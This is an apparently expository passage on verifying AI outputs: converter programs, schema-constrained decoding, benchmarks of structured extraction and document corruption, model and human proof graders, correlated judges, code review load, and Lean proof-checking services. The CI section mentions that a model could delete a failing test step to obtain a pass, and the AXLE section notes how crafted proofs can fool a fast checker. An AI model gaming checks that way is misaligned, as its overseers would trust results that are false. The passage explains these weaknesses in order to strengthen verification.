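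A conversion is easier to check when the model writes a program to do it than when the model converts the data directly. A model that converts the data directly has to copy every value and can get any of them wrong. If it gets each row right 99.9 per cent of the time and its errors are independent, it has a 63 per cent chance of making at least one mistake in 1,000 rows, and finding that mistake requires checking every row. A converter program may have only 15 lines, and it applies the same rules to every row. Testing it on a few rows of each kind, such as rows with a negative amount or a name containing a comma, will therefore expose most of its faults, and property-based tests can generate more rows to try. The user can also run the program on next month's ledger, whereas directly converted data needs a full check every time.

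A program repeats its mistakes, which makes them easier to notice. A program that wrongly expects the month first will stop with an error at the first date after the 12th of a month. The chance that ten random dates from the year all fall on the 12th or earlier is less than one in 10,000. This works only if the program specifies the date format, as `from_csv` does with `%d/%m/%Y`. Some date libraries guess the format separately for each value, so a program that uses one can misread some dates and not others.

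Some conversions need judgement in every row. If the bookkeeper wants a separate file for each kind of expense, somebody has to decide whether "Pizza for volunteers" is catering or staff welfare. The model can return a list of entry numbers and categories, and a program can then sort the original entries into files. The amounts, dates and account numbers never pass through the model, so it can't corrupt them. The program can confirm that every entry has exactly one category, and the user only has to check whether the categories make sense.

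### What constrained decoding guarantees

A language model writes *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, one at a time. At each step it gives every possible token a probability, and software picks one. *Constrained decoding* restricts the choice to tokens that keep the output valid under a schema or grammar, as Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) explain in *The Format Tax*. Suppose the model has just written `"account": ` and gives the digit 7 a probability of 60 per cent, a quotation mark 30 per cent and all other tokens together 10 per cent. The schema requires text, so only a quotation mark can come next. The software sets the other probabilities to zero and scales the quotation mark's up to 100 per cent.

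Output produced this way parses and follows every rule that the software enforces, as long as the model finishes it. In practice, a few calls still fail. *ScrapeGraphAI-100k* (Brach, Vinciguerra and colleagues, 2026) reports that, with the vendors' schema-enforcing modes on, GPT-5.6 followed the schema in 98.8 per cent of calls and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 98.3 per cent. Validating the output again catches these failures and takes almost no computation.

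Constrained decoding can still produce wrong values. With the ledger's schema, it would prevent the account number 731 but allow 00713 in place of 00731. It can even force a wrong value, as when a payment is unpaid and the schema allows only "paid" and "refunded". If the source gives no account number, a schema that requires five digits makes the model invent one. The schema should therefore allow a value such as `null` for missing information.

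Lee and colleagues found that asking models for a format caused most of the accuracy loss often attributed to constrained decoding. They tested six open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on mathematics, science and logic problems. Asking for JSON, XML, Markdown or LaTeX lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points on average, while constrained decoding accounted for 1.6 points. Three of the four commercial models lost little or no accuracy when asked for a format without constrained decoding. One of those three, GPT-5.4-nano, did very badly when constrained decoding forced it to write formats other than JSON.

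Letting the model answer in ordinary prose first and format the answer in a second step recovered most of the loss. This is worth trying when a conversion needs judgement, especially with an open-weight model. The second step is also a conversion, so the user should check that it did not change the answer.

### Valid structure with wrong values

*The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) gave 21 models a source, a question and a schema, and compared each value in their answers with the correct one. One source supported the occupations "country music artist" and "composer". An answer that listed "American country music artist" and "composer" satisfied the schema, but its first value was wrong.

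The best model got 83.0 per cent of values exactly right on text, 67.2 per cent on scanned documents and 23.7 per cent on meeting recordings. The models received the scans and recordings as written transcripts, so their ability to process images or audio can't explain the drop. Singh and colleagues attribute the low score on meetings to the meetings' length. GPT-5.4 led the combined ranking. Its answers satisfied the schema in 99.3 per cent of cases and had every value correct in 46.9 per cent.

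These scores understate how well the models would do in many real uses. The scoring counted "United States" as wrong where the expected answer was "American", and it also counted correct items as wrong if they were in a different order. Singh and colleagues switched reasoning off wherever they could. Many of the text questions required combining facts from two passages, which is harder than copying a value. The company behind the benchmark entered its own model, which came sixth.

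Brach and colleagues collected 93,695 real requests to extract data from web pages, most of them handled by the small, older model GPT-4o-mini. The output satisfied the schema in 96.5 per cent of cases. The rate fell to 20 per cent for schemas with seven or more levels of nesting, and to about 65 per cent for those with at least 200 fields.

Three of the researchers checked 100 outputs from GPT-5-nano against the web pages to find out whether valid answers were also right. All 100 satisfied their schemas, but the researchers edited 77 and changed 272 of the 858 values, or 31.7 per cent. They started from the model's answers, which may have led them to overlook some mistakes. A company that sells extraction software funded the work. GPT-5-nano is a small model, so the figure may not apply to larger ones.

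Strong models can also fail on large schemas. *ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026) tested six leading models of late 2025 on reading PDF documents and filling in JSON files. None produced a valid file for company reports with a 369-field schema. They did best on credit agreements, which were 100 to 250 pages long but needed only 13 fields, so the length of the output seems to matter more than the length of the document. A user with a large schema can ask for one part at a time and join the parts with a program. Here too, valid output was not necessarily accurate. On one type of document, 90 per cent of the outputs were valid but only 12.5 per cent of the fields were right.

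Ferguson and colleagues' scoring method is useful for checking extracted data. Its schema specifies how to compare each field. An identifier must match exactly, a company name may differ in form ("ABC Corp" and "ABC Corporation"), and an amount may differ by up to 0.1 per cent. The method also distinguishes values the model left out from values it invented. For a ledger, the tolerance should be zero, since 0.1 per cent would allow £1,000.00 to become £999.50.

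How often wrong values get past a schema depends on the task. Shapiro and colleagues ran five business tasks with GPT-4o-mini. Automatic scores flagged 642 of 1,194 schema-valid outputs (54 per cent) as possibly wrong when the task was to extract fields from invoices and complaints, but only 9 of 737 when it was to summarise reports. The two tasks used different scores, and nobody had confirmed the flagged errors by hand.

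The choice of format can also make mistakes easier to see. In *Parsed, Plausible, Wrong*, Ahmed, Dunaev and colleagues (2026) trained two small models to turn spoken pizza orders into structured ones. The larger model made *silent* errors, where the output parsed but was wrong, on 10.3 per cent of orders with the benchmark's own bracketed format and 4.5 per cent with a format made of ordinary words, such as `pizza 1 extra cheese pepperoni`.

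Overall accuracy was almost the same, at 85.8 and 87.5 per cent. But with the word format, more of the failures were outputs that didn't parse or orders that the model refused, which a program can detect. Silent errors made up 73 per cent of the failures with brackets and 36 per cent with words. These are small models trained for a single task, so a user with another model would have to measure the effect again.

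### DELEGATE-52

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) used round trips to test how well models preserve a document over a long series of edits. Microsoft Research released the paper's benchmark, DELEGATE-52, in April 2026. The benchmark has 310 sets of real documents from 52 fields of work, including accounting, crystallography, genealogy and sheet music.

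Every task comes with an instruction that reverses it. In one task, the model splits a non-profit's ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merges them back into one file in date order. Each step takes place in a fresh session, so the model can't look back at the original. A perfect model would restore the document exactly. The researchers chained ten round trips, or 20 interactions, and compared the document with the original after each round trip.

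To compare the two documents, the researchers wrote a separate program for each field of work. The recipe program, for example, converts the ingredients, steps and tips into a common form, in which 200 g and 0.2 kg of butter are equal, and weights them at 40, 40 and 20 per cent of the score. The researchers also tried the simpler method of asking GPT-5.4 how similar the documents were, but on the harder cases its ratings explained less than a quarter of the variation in the programs' scores.

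All 19 models damaged the documents. The three best had these average scores out of 100:

| Model | After 2 interactions | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 |

The average loss was about 25 points for these three and 50 points for all 19. The paper describes the 25-point loss as corrupting 25 per cent of a document's content, but the score is a weighted measure of similarity, so the loss doesn't mean that a quarter of the words were wrong.

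The researchers considered a model ready for such work in a field if it still scored at least 98 after 20 interactions. Python code was the only field in which most models (17 of 19) met this threshold. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model, met it in 11 of the 52 fields.

Most of the damage came from a few large failures, although the averages look like a slow decline. Round trips in which a document lost at least ten points accounted for about 80 per cent of the total loss. Only 38 per cent of Gemini's runs had such a failure. A user who tries a few conversions and finds them perfect could therefore still lose a large part of the next document.

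Weaker models mainly deleted content, which a simple count would detect. The leading models mainly changed content instead, as with the swapped amounts in the ledger, so only comparing the records would find the errors.

Longer documents degraded more. After 20 interactions, GPT-5.4 scored 91.4 on documents of about 1,000 tokens and 59.9 on documents of about 10,000. Removing the extra files, which were on the same topic but weren't needed for the tasks, raised its score in the main test from 71.5 to 77.8. Together, these results suggest that it is better to give a model small pieces of a document and no unnecessary material.

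Laban and colleagues gave four GPT models tools to read files, write files and run code, which lowered the models' final scores by an average of 6 points. GPT-5.4, the best of the four, dropped from 71.5 to 68.3. The models mostly rewrote files by hand, and even GPT-5.4 used code for only 45 per cent of its edits.

This is weak evidence against using converter programs. The researchers describe their tool set-up as basic, and they deliberately left out tasks that a short program could do, such as sorting a spreadsheet. Converting the ledger from CSV to JSON is that kind of task. The good results for Python don't show that models write correct converters either, because they measure how well models preserve existing code.

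The researchers also warn against applying the scores to other settings. The test used documents of a few thousand tokens, along with 8,000 to 12,000 tokens of these extra files, and the user never reviewed an edit or asked for a correction. Someone who converts a file once and checks it would lose much less than the final scores suggest, though real documents are often longer than those in the test. Newer models probably do better, since GPT-4o scored 14.7 and GPT-5.4, released 16 months later in March 2026, scored 71.5.

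### What a round trip can miss

Write g for the conversion and h for the reverse step. A round trip succeeds if h(g(x)) = x, where x is the source file. If this holds for every source, the conversion has lost no information. Two different sources x and y can't produce the same result, because if g(x) = g(y), then x = h(g(x)) = h(g(y)) = y. But the result could still be wrong, in three ways:

- *The model changes nothing.* If it returns the source in both directions, the round trip is perfect. Parsing catches this when the target is a different format, but not when the task is to rearrange a file in the same format.
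- *Two errors cancel.* The model that exchanged day and month did so again on the way back.
- *The reverse step repairs the damage.* A model that sees 731 among five-digit account numbers may restore the zeros, and the bookkeeper never learns that they are missing from the JSON file.

Laban and colleagues had GPT-5.4 classify 12,409 steps. It judged that the models had attempted at least part of the task in 93.8 per cent of them, but only part of it in 16.7 per cent. A partial edit is easier to reverse, so the scores may be too high.

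They consider cancelling errors very unlikely because models' errors are partly random. That assumption is reasonable for a slip in a single value, but not for a consistent misreading like the one that swapped the dates, because a model can repeat that misreading in a fresh session.

*INVAR-Agri* (Oksanen, 2026) provides direct evidence that a reverse step can hide mistakes. Oksanen studied translations of operator manuals for farm machinery. He trained one copy of a small translation model, EuroLLM-1.7B, on a manufacturer's manuals to translate other languages back into English. The test used 5,332 errors planted in translations into 24 languages, such as a service interval of 300 hours instead of 30, or "should" instead of "must".

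Excluding errors that removed a condition, 87 per cent of the planted errors were still visible in the English back-translation before training, but only 67 per cent were after it. For errors that weakened an obligation, the figure fell from 94 to 30 per cent. The trained model had learned what such manuals usually contain, and often wrote that instead of translating the text it was given. Standard measures of translation quality also rose, so a manufacturer who looked only at those would have thought the check had improved.

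Oksanen trained another copy of the model to read the English and the translation together and report any differences. On the same errors, the detection rate rose from 22 to 90 per cent. The checker was less reliable on real text, and most of the alerts Oksanen sampled from unaltered Finnish manuals were false. A simple program that compared numbers and units caught both kinds of planted change, but it also flagged harmless differences in how they were written. The study covers one small model and one manufacturer, and much of the test text also appeared in the training manuals, which made it easier for the model to fill in the expected wording. A model that back-translates a formal statement may also fill in the wording it expects.

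Ordinary code is better for the reverse step because it isn't biased towards likely content. If the code is correct and never turns two different JSON files into the same CSV file, a successful round trip proves that the conversion is correct. Let x be the CSV source, c(x) the correct JSON file, g(x) the model's JSON file and h the reverse program. Since h is correct, h(c(x)) = x. If the round trip succeeds, h(g(x)) = x as well, so g(x) and c(x) must be the same file.

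That last condition is easy to break by accident. A reverse program that pads every account number to five digits turns both 731 and 00731 into 00731, so it hides the lost zeros, as a helpful model might. The program should change only what the format requires, such as the order of the day, month and year, and copy everything else exactly. JSON files that differ only in spacing or field order also give the same CSV file, but those differences are harmless.

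Sometimes only a model can do the reverse step, for example when the conversion turns a table into prose. The model should work in a new session without the source, since otherwise it could copy the original. The user can also test the model by planting mistakes, as Oksanen did. For example, the user can change ten values in the converted document before the model converts it back. If only seven changes appear in the result, some mistakes are lost in the reverse step, and a result that matches the source is weak evidence that the conversion was correct.

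## When the checker is another model or a person

Planting mistakes is a way to test any checker, and it matters most when no program can decide whether an output is correct. Another language model or a person then checks the output, as with proofs in ordinary prose, summaries of research and changes to large programs. Neither has a proven bound on f, the share of wrong outputs it accepts, so f has to be measured, and a measurement from one kind of task may not hold for another.

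The rate can also depend on how well the output is written. Style doesn't affect a proof assistant, but a reader may take confident prose and neat formulas as signs of careful work. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) points out that after one false claim in a prose proof, every later step can still follow logically, so the error may be hard to see. If a model's outputs become more convincing faster than they become more accurate, f rises.

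### Models that grade prose proofs

Two papers from November 2025 made model graders look promising. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a model that writes proofs and looks for faults in them, with a second check on whether the reported faults are real. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), which introduced Google's IMO-Bench, presents an automatic grader for olympiad-style proofs. Its scores correlated at 0.93 to 0.96 with those of human experts. This correlation is weak evidence about f, because a grader that gave every proof two marks too many could still correlate perfectly with the experts.

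In *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026), 48 experts graded more than 1,300 model-written proofs of university-level problems. Seven models then graded the same proofs, using marking guides that the experts had revised. The strongest model, GPT-5.2 Pro, accepted 38 per cent of the proofs that the experts had failed, and Llama 4 Maverick accepted 74.8 per cent. Llama and one other model tended to give higher marks to proofs with more typeset formulas, although the effect was small and GPT-5.2 Pro didn't show it. Several models were too generous in combinatorics and too harsh in complex analysis, where experts allowed proofs to omit routine steps.

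Other set-ups gave much lower rates. Grayzel (2026), in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, used three cheap models to judge 1,000 olympiad proofs and gave them a correct solution for comparison. *Scaling Mathematical Proof Supervision from Structured Textbooks* (2026) compared human verdicts on 600 items with eight votes by a model. Some of the rates below follow by arithmetic from the published totals:

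| Study | Rule for a pass | Wrong proofs accepted | Correct proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gonzalez and colleagues | GPT-5.2 Pro passes it | 38% | 9% |
| Grayzel | Two of three models pass it | 16% | 9% |
| Grayzel | All three models pass it | 7% | 22% |
| *Scaling Mathematical Proof Supervision from Structured Textbooks* | All eight votes find no error | 7% | 21% |

Even 7 per cent is too high for hard problems. If Grayzel's strictest rule had the same error rates on problems that a model solves 5 per cent of the time, only about 37 per cent of the proofs that passed would be correct.

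The correct solution that Grayzel supplied also makes grading easier. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured how much such help matters in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* They made 48 test solutions by taking correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and planting errors that should lose a chosen number of marks out of seven. They measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect, 0 is what chance would give, and large differences in marks count far more than small ones. Two human experts reached 0.76. No model reached 0.70 with a correct solution and a marking scheme, and none got above 0.53 without them. The researchers also ran the instructions from Google's grader on four other models with both aids, and these scored between 0.26 and 0.55.

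The sample is small, but the lower figure is the relevant one for most users, because people who ask a model to check a new proof seldom already have a correct one.

This may explain why researchers disagree about cheap graders. Grayzel found that GPT-OSS-120B, at $0.0016 per proof, matched human verdicts about as often as Claude Opus 4.7, which cost about a hundred times as much. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) tried three cheaper graders, including GPT-OSS-120B, and dropped them because they were inaccurate or favoured proofs by certain models. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) found that, in a test without correct solutions, small models were up to about 10 percentage points less accurate than the leading ones and changed their verdicts more often when asked again.

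Naik and colleagues also looked at how small graders miss errors. Some repeat the flawed reasoning and approve it. Others notice a gap, fill it with an argument of their own and pass the proof as if the writer had supplied that argument. One of their prompts uses this tendency by asking the model to repair the proof and reject it if the repair is more than trivial. With 12 such prompts, GPT-OSS-120B found all but 3 of 140 known errors. But a user can't simply reject every proof that any prompt flags, because the strictest prompts flagged up to 37.3 per cent of correct proofs.

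A grader does better when it searches for errors and judges them in separate steps. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which one step goes through the proof in ever smaller pieces and lists possible errors. The other step takes a single listed error and decides whether it is real and serious enough to invalidate the proof. This system and a simpler method, repeated votes on whole proofs, both used GPT-OSS-120B and were allowed to reject 5 per cent of correct proofs. Voting accepted 62 per cent of the wrong proofs on a set of competition problems and 64 per cent on research problems. Separating the steps lowered these figures to 30 and 42 per cent.

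They chose a weak model so that the test would imitate problems that are too hard for the grader. The rates are for a user who already knows where to set the pass mark. Their system also reported mistakes in all 11 OpenAI preprints they gave it. A mathematician can check a named mistake quickly, so a grader can be useful for the errors it finds even when a pass from it is only weak evidence that the work is correct.

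The best results come from small samples of research mathematics. In *QED* (2026), a grader built on GPT-5.5 accepted 17 of 214 candidate proofs, and experts confirmed all 17. With so few accepted proofs, the error rate among them could still be as high as 16 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, and these counts don't show how many of the 197 rejected proofs were correct. A step-by-step grader in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) rejected all 10 invalid proofs and accepted 8 of 11 valid ones, but with only 10 invalid proofs, f could still be as high as 26 per cent.

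### Judges that share their mistakes

Extra judges add less when they share errors. Suppose each of three judges accepts 20 out of every 100 wrong proofs. If their errors are independent, all three accept only 0.8 of the 100 on average (0.2³ = 0.008). Now suppose 10 of the 100 contain a mistake that none of the judges can recognise, and each judge independently misses one in nine of the other 90. Each judge still accepts 20 on average, but all three now accept 10.1. Adding six more such judges would lower that only to 10.0.

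A standard formula converts k judges into an equivalent number of independent ones:

k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Here r is the average correlation between two judges' errors. It is 0.44 in the example, so the three judges are worth about 1.6 independent ones. As k grows, the formula approaches 1/r, so no number of these judges is worth more than 2.25 independent ones.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found almost the same correlation, 0.39, among nine models from seven companies, which makes them equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. The models had to decide what one sentence implies about another. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9 per cent of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99 per cent of the time. People often disagree on such questions, so the figures may not apply to proofs. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026)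 found that ten judges were equivalent to 3.5 independent ones, and that changing the model family, the prompt or the random seed used in training did not remove the shared errors.

Unanimous votes on proofs can also miss errors. In the textbook study, people found substantive errors in 7.5 per cent of the items that had passed all eight votes and in 30.2 per cent of those with a single vote against, so one objection is a good reason to look more closely.

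Judges also differ in quality, and equal votes let the poor ones drown out the good. Weaver, a system by Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, estimates each judge's quality mostly from how often the judges agree. Let p be the share of answers that are correct, which the user estimates from a labelled 1 per cent of the data. If judge i accepts a share cᵢ of the right answers and fᵢ of the wrong ones, and the judges err independently, then judges i and j both accept an answer with probability

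p·cᵢcⱼ + (1 − p)·fᵢfⱼ

The user can count how often each judge accepts an answer and how often each pair accepts the same one. With three or more judges, the user can solve for every c and f from these counts. Two judges both accept an answer more often than chance by p(1 − p)(cᵢ − fᵢ)(cⱼ − fⱼ). A judge that agrees strongly with many others is therefore probably good at telling right answers from wrong ones, and gets more weight.

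Weaver used its weighted scores to choose among many answers that Llama 3.3 70B gave to reasoning and maths questions. On average, 87.7 per cent of the chosen answers were right, about the same as for o3-mini, a much stronger model at the time. The weighted scores did 17.1 per cent better than giving every judge the same weight. A single small model trained on Weaver's scores kept nearly all the accuracy with a tiny fraction of the computation.

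The method depends on judges making independent errors, which the later studies show to be rare. Two judges that make the same mistakes also agree more often than chance, and the equations then count that agreement as evidence that both are accurate. Weaver also picks the answer it rates best from a set, even if all of them are wrong. A user checking a single proof gets a score, but still has to find out how often wrong proofs score that high.

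### What people catch and what it costs

People are the usual standard for judging models, but they also make mistakes. Ospanov and colleagues cite an agreement rate of 90.4 per cent between human graders who mark competition answers simply right or wrong. When two graders disagree, one of them is wrong, so on average each errs in at least 4.8 per cent of cases. The true rate may be higher, because graders also agree when they both miss the same error. In Ospanov and colleagues' own study, experts gave exactly the same mark out of seven only 58 per cent of the time. METR's maintainers were also inconsistent when they judged human patches. None of these figures separately measures how often people miss errors in a model's output, so a team that relies on reviewers should measure that directly.

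Careful review is also slow. Experts spent more than 1,000 hours reviewing about 1,300 proofs for *QEDBENCH*, or roughly 45 minutes per proof, and two experts read many of them. If a model filters the proofs first, the average number an expert must read to find a correct one is 1 divided by the chance that a proof the model passes is correct. With p = 0.05 and the error rates of GPT-5.2 Pro, that is about nine proofs, which takes nearly seven hours. Without the filter, the expert would read 20 on average, which takes 15 hours.

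Companies have met the same limit in code review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests (proposed code changes accepted into the program) per engineer within a year. The monthly number of pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The researchers attribute an increase of about 1.5 times to AI, though they are more certain that AI raised the number than of how much it did.

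Total volume roughly tripled, while the number of reviewers grew only by half. The company closed the gap mainly by handing reviews to AI tools:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Pull requests that the company labelled as AI-authored took about 20 per cent longer to get from the first human review to merging, including time spent waiting as well as reading, after adjusting for their size and author. They went through no more rounds of review than others, but *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations that found 11.8 per cent more rounds for AI-generated code.

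Human review is often reduced elsewhere, though AI may not always be the cause. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source pull requests by people working with AI closed without explicit review. In public projects by AI developers, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that human review was typically about 8 percentage points less common for pull requests with traces of AI use. Weighting the figures by contributor removed the gap, which suggests that a few prolific people accounted for it.

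At the company He and colleagues studied, the merge rate fell only from 91 to 85 per cent, and the share of pull requests that undid earlier changes, known as reverts, fell slightly. The merge rate is weak evidence that quality held up, because it depends on the reviewers as much as on the code. Suppose that 90 per cent of proposed changes are sound, and that reviewers approve 98 per cent of the sound ones and 30 per cent of the faulty ones, so that they merge 91 per cent overall. If only 85 per cent are sound and hurried reviewers approve 52 per cent of the faulty ones, they still merge 91 per cent, but the faulty share of merged code rises from about 3 to 9 per cent.

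Reverts are better evidence because they come after the merge, and a surge of badly broken code should have produced more of them. Developers also didn't make unusually many bug fixes in the two weeks after their AI-authored changes. For these reasons, He and colleagues see evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But a revert happens only if somebody notices the fault and chooses to undo the change. Neither rate captures faults that surface months later, security holes that nobody has found or code that is merely hard to maintain.

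### A procedure for mixed outputs

Most outputs contain some parts that a program can check and others that need judgement. Suppose a user asks for a summary of several research papers and gets 120 claims: 50 figures, 30 quotations and 40 statements about what the findings mean. The user can check it in four steps:

1. Move every part that can be checked exactly to a program.
2. Ask for sources or intermediate results that make the rest cheaper to check.
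3. Read a random sample of what remains, and all of the claims that matter most.
4. Measure the grader, whether a model or a person, on outputs with planted errors.

A program can look up each quotation in the papers, compare the figures with the published tables and redo any sums. In a code review, the tests should run first, so that nobody spends time on a change that fails them. A computer algebra program or Lean can check parts of a prose proof. *LeanSide* (2026) translates prose proofs into Lean step by step, and in a trial with 137 proofs it rarely passed one that was wrong or incomplete. But it marked 15 of the 56 fully correct proofs as wrong or incomplete, so a person should look at the proofs it rejects.

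The user can ask for the passage and page number supporting each of the 40 statements of meaning. A proof is easier to check if the model states each intermediate result separately and names the earlier results it uses. Code is easier to review as several small changes, each with its own purpose and tests.

Sampling works if a few errors are tolerable. If 4 of the 40 statements are wrong, a random sample of 10 has a 30 per cent chance of containing none of them, and a sample of 20 has a 5 per cent chance. Finding one error in the sample is a reason to read the rest. The sample should be random because people tend to check what already looks odd, and so can miss fluent mistakes. The reader should check every claim that the conclusion depends on. Sampling the summary can't reveal omissions, so to find those the reader has to start from the papers and check whether the summary includes their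 main results and caveats.

For the planted-error audit, someone copies outputs that experts have already checked, changes some of them and records every change. The grader should not know which outputs were changed. If the grader catches 24 of 30 planted errors, f is about 20 per cent for errors of that kind. The unaltered outputs show how often the grader raises false alarms. f also gives a rough estimate of how many errors the grader misses in new work. A reviewer who catches 80 per cent of planted errors and finds 8 real ones has probably missed about 2 more.

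That estimate holds only if the planted errors are as hard to find as the real ones. Ospanov and colleagues also had a model plant errors, and graders matched the intended marks slightly better on those than on errors planted by people. An audit with machine-made errors can therefore overestimate the grader's accuracy, which is another reason to prefer the writing model's own mistakes.

For some outputs, checking takes so long that it has to be planned before the model writes anything. A model can write a 1,500-word essay in under a minute, but if the essay makes 60 factual claims and each takes five minutes to look up, checking it takes five hours. Asking the model for the exact source passage behind each claim might cut this to an hour. Someone who could research and write the essay by hand in four hours would then save three hours by using the model, instead of losing one.

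The user can often do better by first making a list of checked facts, then telling the model to write the essay from that list alone. The reader can then check the essay without looking anything up, by comparing it with the list to find claims that were added or distorted.

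## Services that check outputs automatically

By December 2026, free tools and hosted services could do much of this checking. Users of a hosted service don't have to install software or find a large enough computer. The checks still need a written specification, and in several of these services a model can write it or does so by default.

### Checking a finished proof

Comparator, which the Lean and Mathlib communities ran on the Riemann Hypothesis proof in November 2026, is free but takes some setup. Its sandbox works only on Linux, and Reservoir describes the substitute for other systems as a development aid. Lean's public leaderboard, lean-eval, runs comparator automatically, but only on solutions submitted for its own problems.

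*SafeVerify*, another free tool, compares a compiled Lean file that contains the required statements with one that contains the proofs. The user has to compile both files in a sandbox first. The tool replays the submitted proofs through the kernel, but it doesn't replay the libraries they import. It also doesn't look for `implemented_by`, a keyword that makes Lean run different code from the code a proof describes. This matters when the user wants a verified program and not just a theorem.

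The main hosted checker is AXLE, the Axiom Lean Engine, which Axiom Math opened to the public in March 2026. It's free and doesn't require a Lean installation. The user sends its `verify_proof` tool a formal statement, with `sorry` in place of the proof, and a candidate proof. The tool rejects the candidate if it is incomplete, uses an axiom beyond the standard three, or proves a different statement.

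Unlike comparator, `verify_proof` doesn't replay the proof, so it can miss a false theorem that code has inserted into Lean's records. Axiom Math acknowledged this weakness in its `verify_proof` documentation in November 2026, said it didn't expect to fix the problem, and recommended slower tools for untrusted code.

Xin, Schneidman and colleagues (2026), in *AXLE*, measured what this shortcut saves. They ran 1,000 requests from the service's own traffic through three checkers on the same machine:

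| Checker | Median time | Requests per hour |
|---|---|---|
| `verify_proof` | 0.97 s | about 1,550 |
| SafeVerify | 10.1 s | about 385 |
| Comparator | 95.7 s | about 94 |

Comparator finished 938 of the requests within the ten-minute limit, accepting 58 and rejecting 880, and `verify_proof` gave the same verdict on every one. If comparator's verdicts were right, the false acceptance rate of `verify_proof` on such requests is below about 0.34 per cent by the rule of three. `verify_proof` and SafeVerify disagreed on seven requests, all of which SafeVerify rejected because of how Lean names private helper theorems.

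This is good evidence for ordinary use, although the company tested its own product and many of the 880 rejections may have been easy. It provides little evidence about how the checker would handle a model that has learned to exploit it, and Xin and colleagues accept that someone can deliberately craft a false proof that passes. A user with many candidates can run `verify_proof` on all of them and comparator only on those that pass. At the measured speeds, this would take about an hour and a quarter for the 1,000 requests, compared with nearly 11 hours for comparator alone.

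Some of AXLE's settings can mislead a user who looks only at whether the result is positive:

- The simpler `check` tool reports `okay` for any file that compiles, even one with `sorry` in it. Axiom Math's *AXLE* documentation recommends `verify_proof` to anyone who wants a single verdict on a proof.
- A user can list helper theorems that may stay unproved. Since July 2026, errors and extra axioms inside those proofs have also gone unnoticed, according to Axiom Math's *Changelog*.
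- By default, the service replaces the file's imports with its own standard ones. It returns the code that it actually checked, which the user should compare with the original.
- The user chooses the version of Lean. The newest one that the company had added by the end of July was 4.32.0, which predates that summer's kernel fixes, so it's worth looking for a later one.

AXLE also cannot check the largest proofs, such as the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis. It takes one file at a time, and in August 2026 it limited each request to 16 gigabytes of memory and 15 minutes.

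Axiom Math's pre-release documentation from February 2026 describes a `comparator` tool that would have run the stricter check on the company's machines, but only for Lean 4.21.0. The tool was not among the 14 at the public launch or in the August 2026 list, so users will probably need to run comparator themselves.

### Services that also search for a proof

Harmonic's Aristotle searches for proofs as well as checking them. Anyone has been able to sign up since January 2026 (Sharpe, 2026, *Aristotle's waitlist is gone*). According to Harmonic's *Aristotle SDK* page, a user can submit a Lean project with `sorry` in place of some proofs, or a mathematics paper for the service to translate into Lean. Sharpe found that it filled in simple gaps faster than he did, though he didn't much like the look of the proofs. Untidiness makes a proof harder to maintain but doesn't affect its validity.

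If the user has already written the theorem, the only question is whether Aristotle's proof is valid. The user needs to review the theorem as carefully as any other autoformalised statement if Aristotle wrote that too.

Logical Intelligence's Aleph Prover does a narrower job, trying to prove a theorem that the user names in a Lean file. In May 2026 it was available through a website and, for accounts with API access, a command-line program. Logical Intelligence's *Aleph Prover CLI* page shows how to limit the time and money spent on each request. The program writes the proof into the user's file, so the user should check that nothing else has changed.

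A user doesn't have to trust either company's verdict on a Lean proof, because comparator can check the proof against the user's own statement.

### Checking code

A *continuous integration* (CI) service runs a project's tests on a clean machine whenever somebody proposes a change. The project's developers write the tests and a configuration file that lists the commands to run. A pass means those commands succeeded on that machine. A model that can edit the configuration file can remove a failing step to get a pass, so this file needs the same protection as the tests.

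Harmonic extended Aristotle to software in C and chip designs in Verilog in October 2026, as CNA's *Robinhood CEO's AI startup Harmonic expands into software, chip design verification* reported. The service is meant to run on every saved change, as CI tests do, but it tries to prove properties of the code instead of testing it. Harmonic's *Aristotle* page describes these steps:

1. A compiler translates the C program into Lean. It follows fixed rules and doesn't use a model.
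2. The compiler also turns any assertions in the program into theorems. If the user describes a property in English instead, a model writes the theorem.
3. Aristotle searches for a proof, and Lean checks each step.

Harmonic claims that a result "never rests on the AI being right". This is true of the proof, but if a model wrote the theorem from an English description, the result still depends on the model having translated it correctly. The example on Harmonic's page is a file named after Heartbleed, a 2014 flaw that let attackers read a server's memory. The property to be proved is that a server's response is never longer than the request. This rules out that kind of leak, but a server that always sent an empty response would also satisfy it, just as the empty list satisfied the faulty specification of sorting.

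The user also has to trust Harmonic's translation of C into Lean and the ordinary compiler that builds the finished program.

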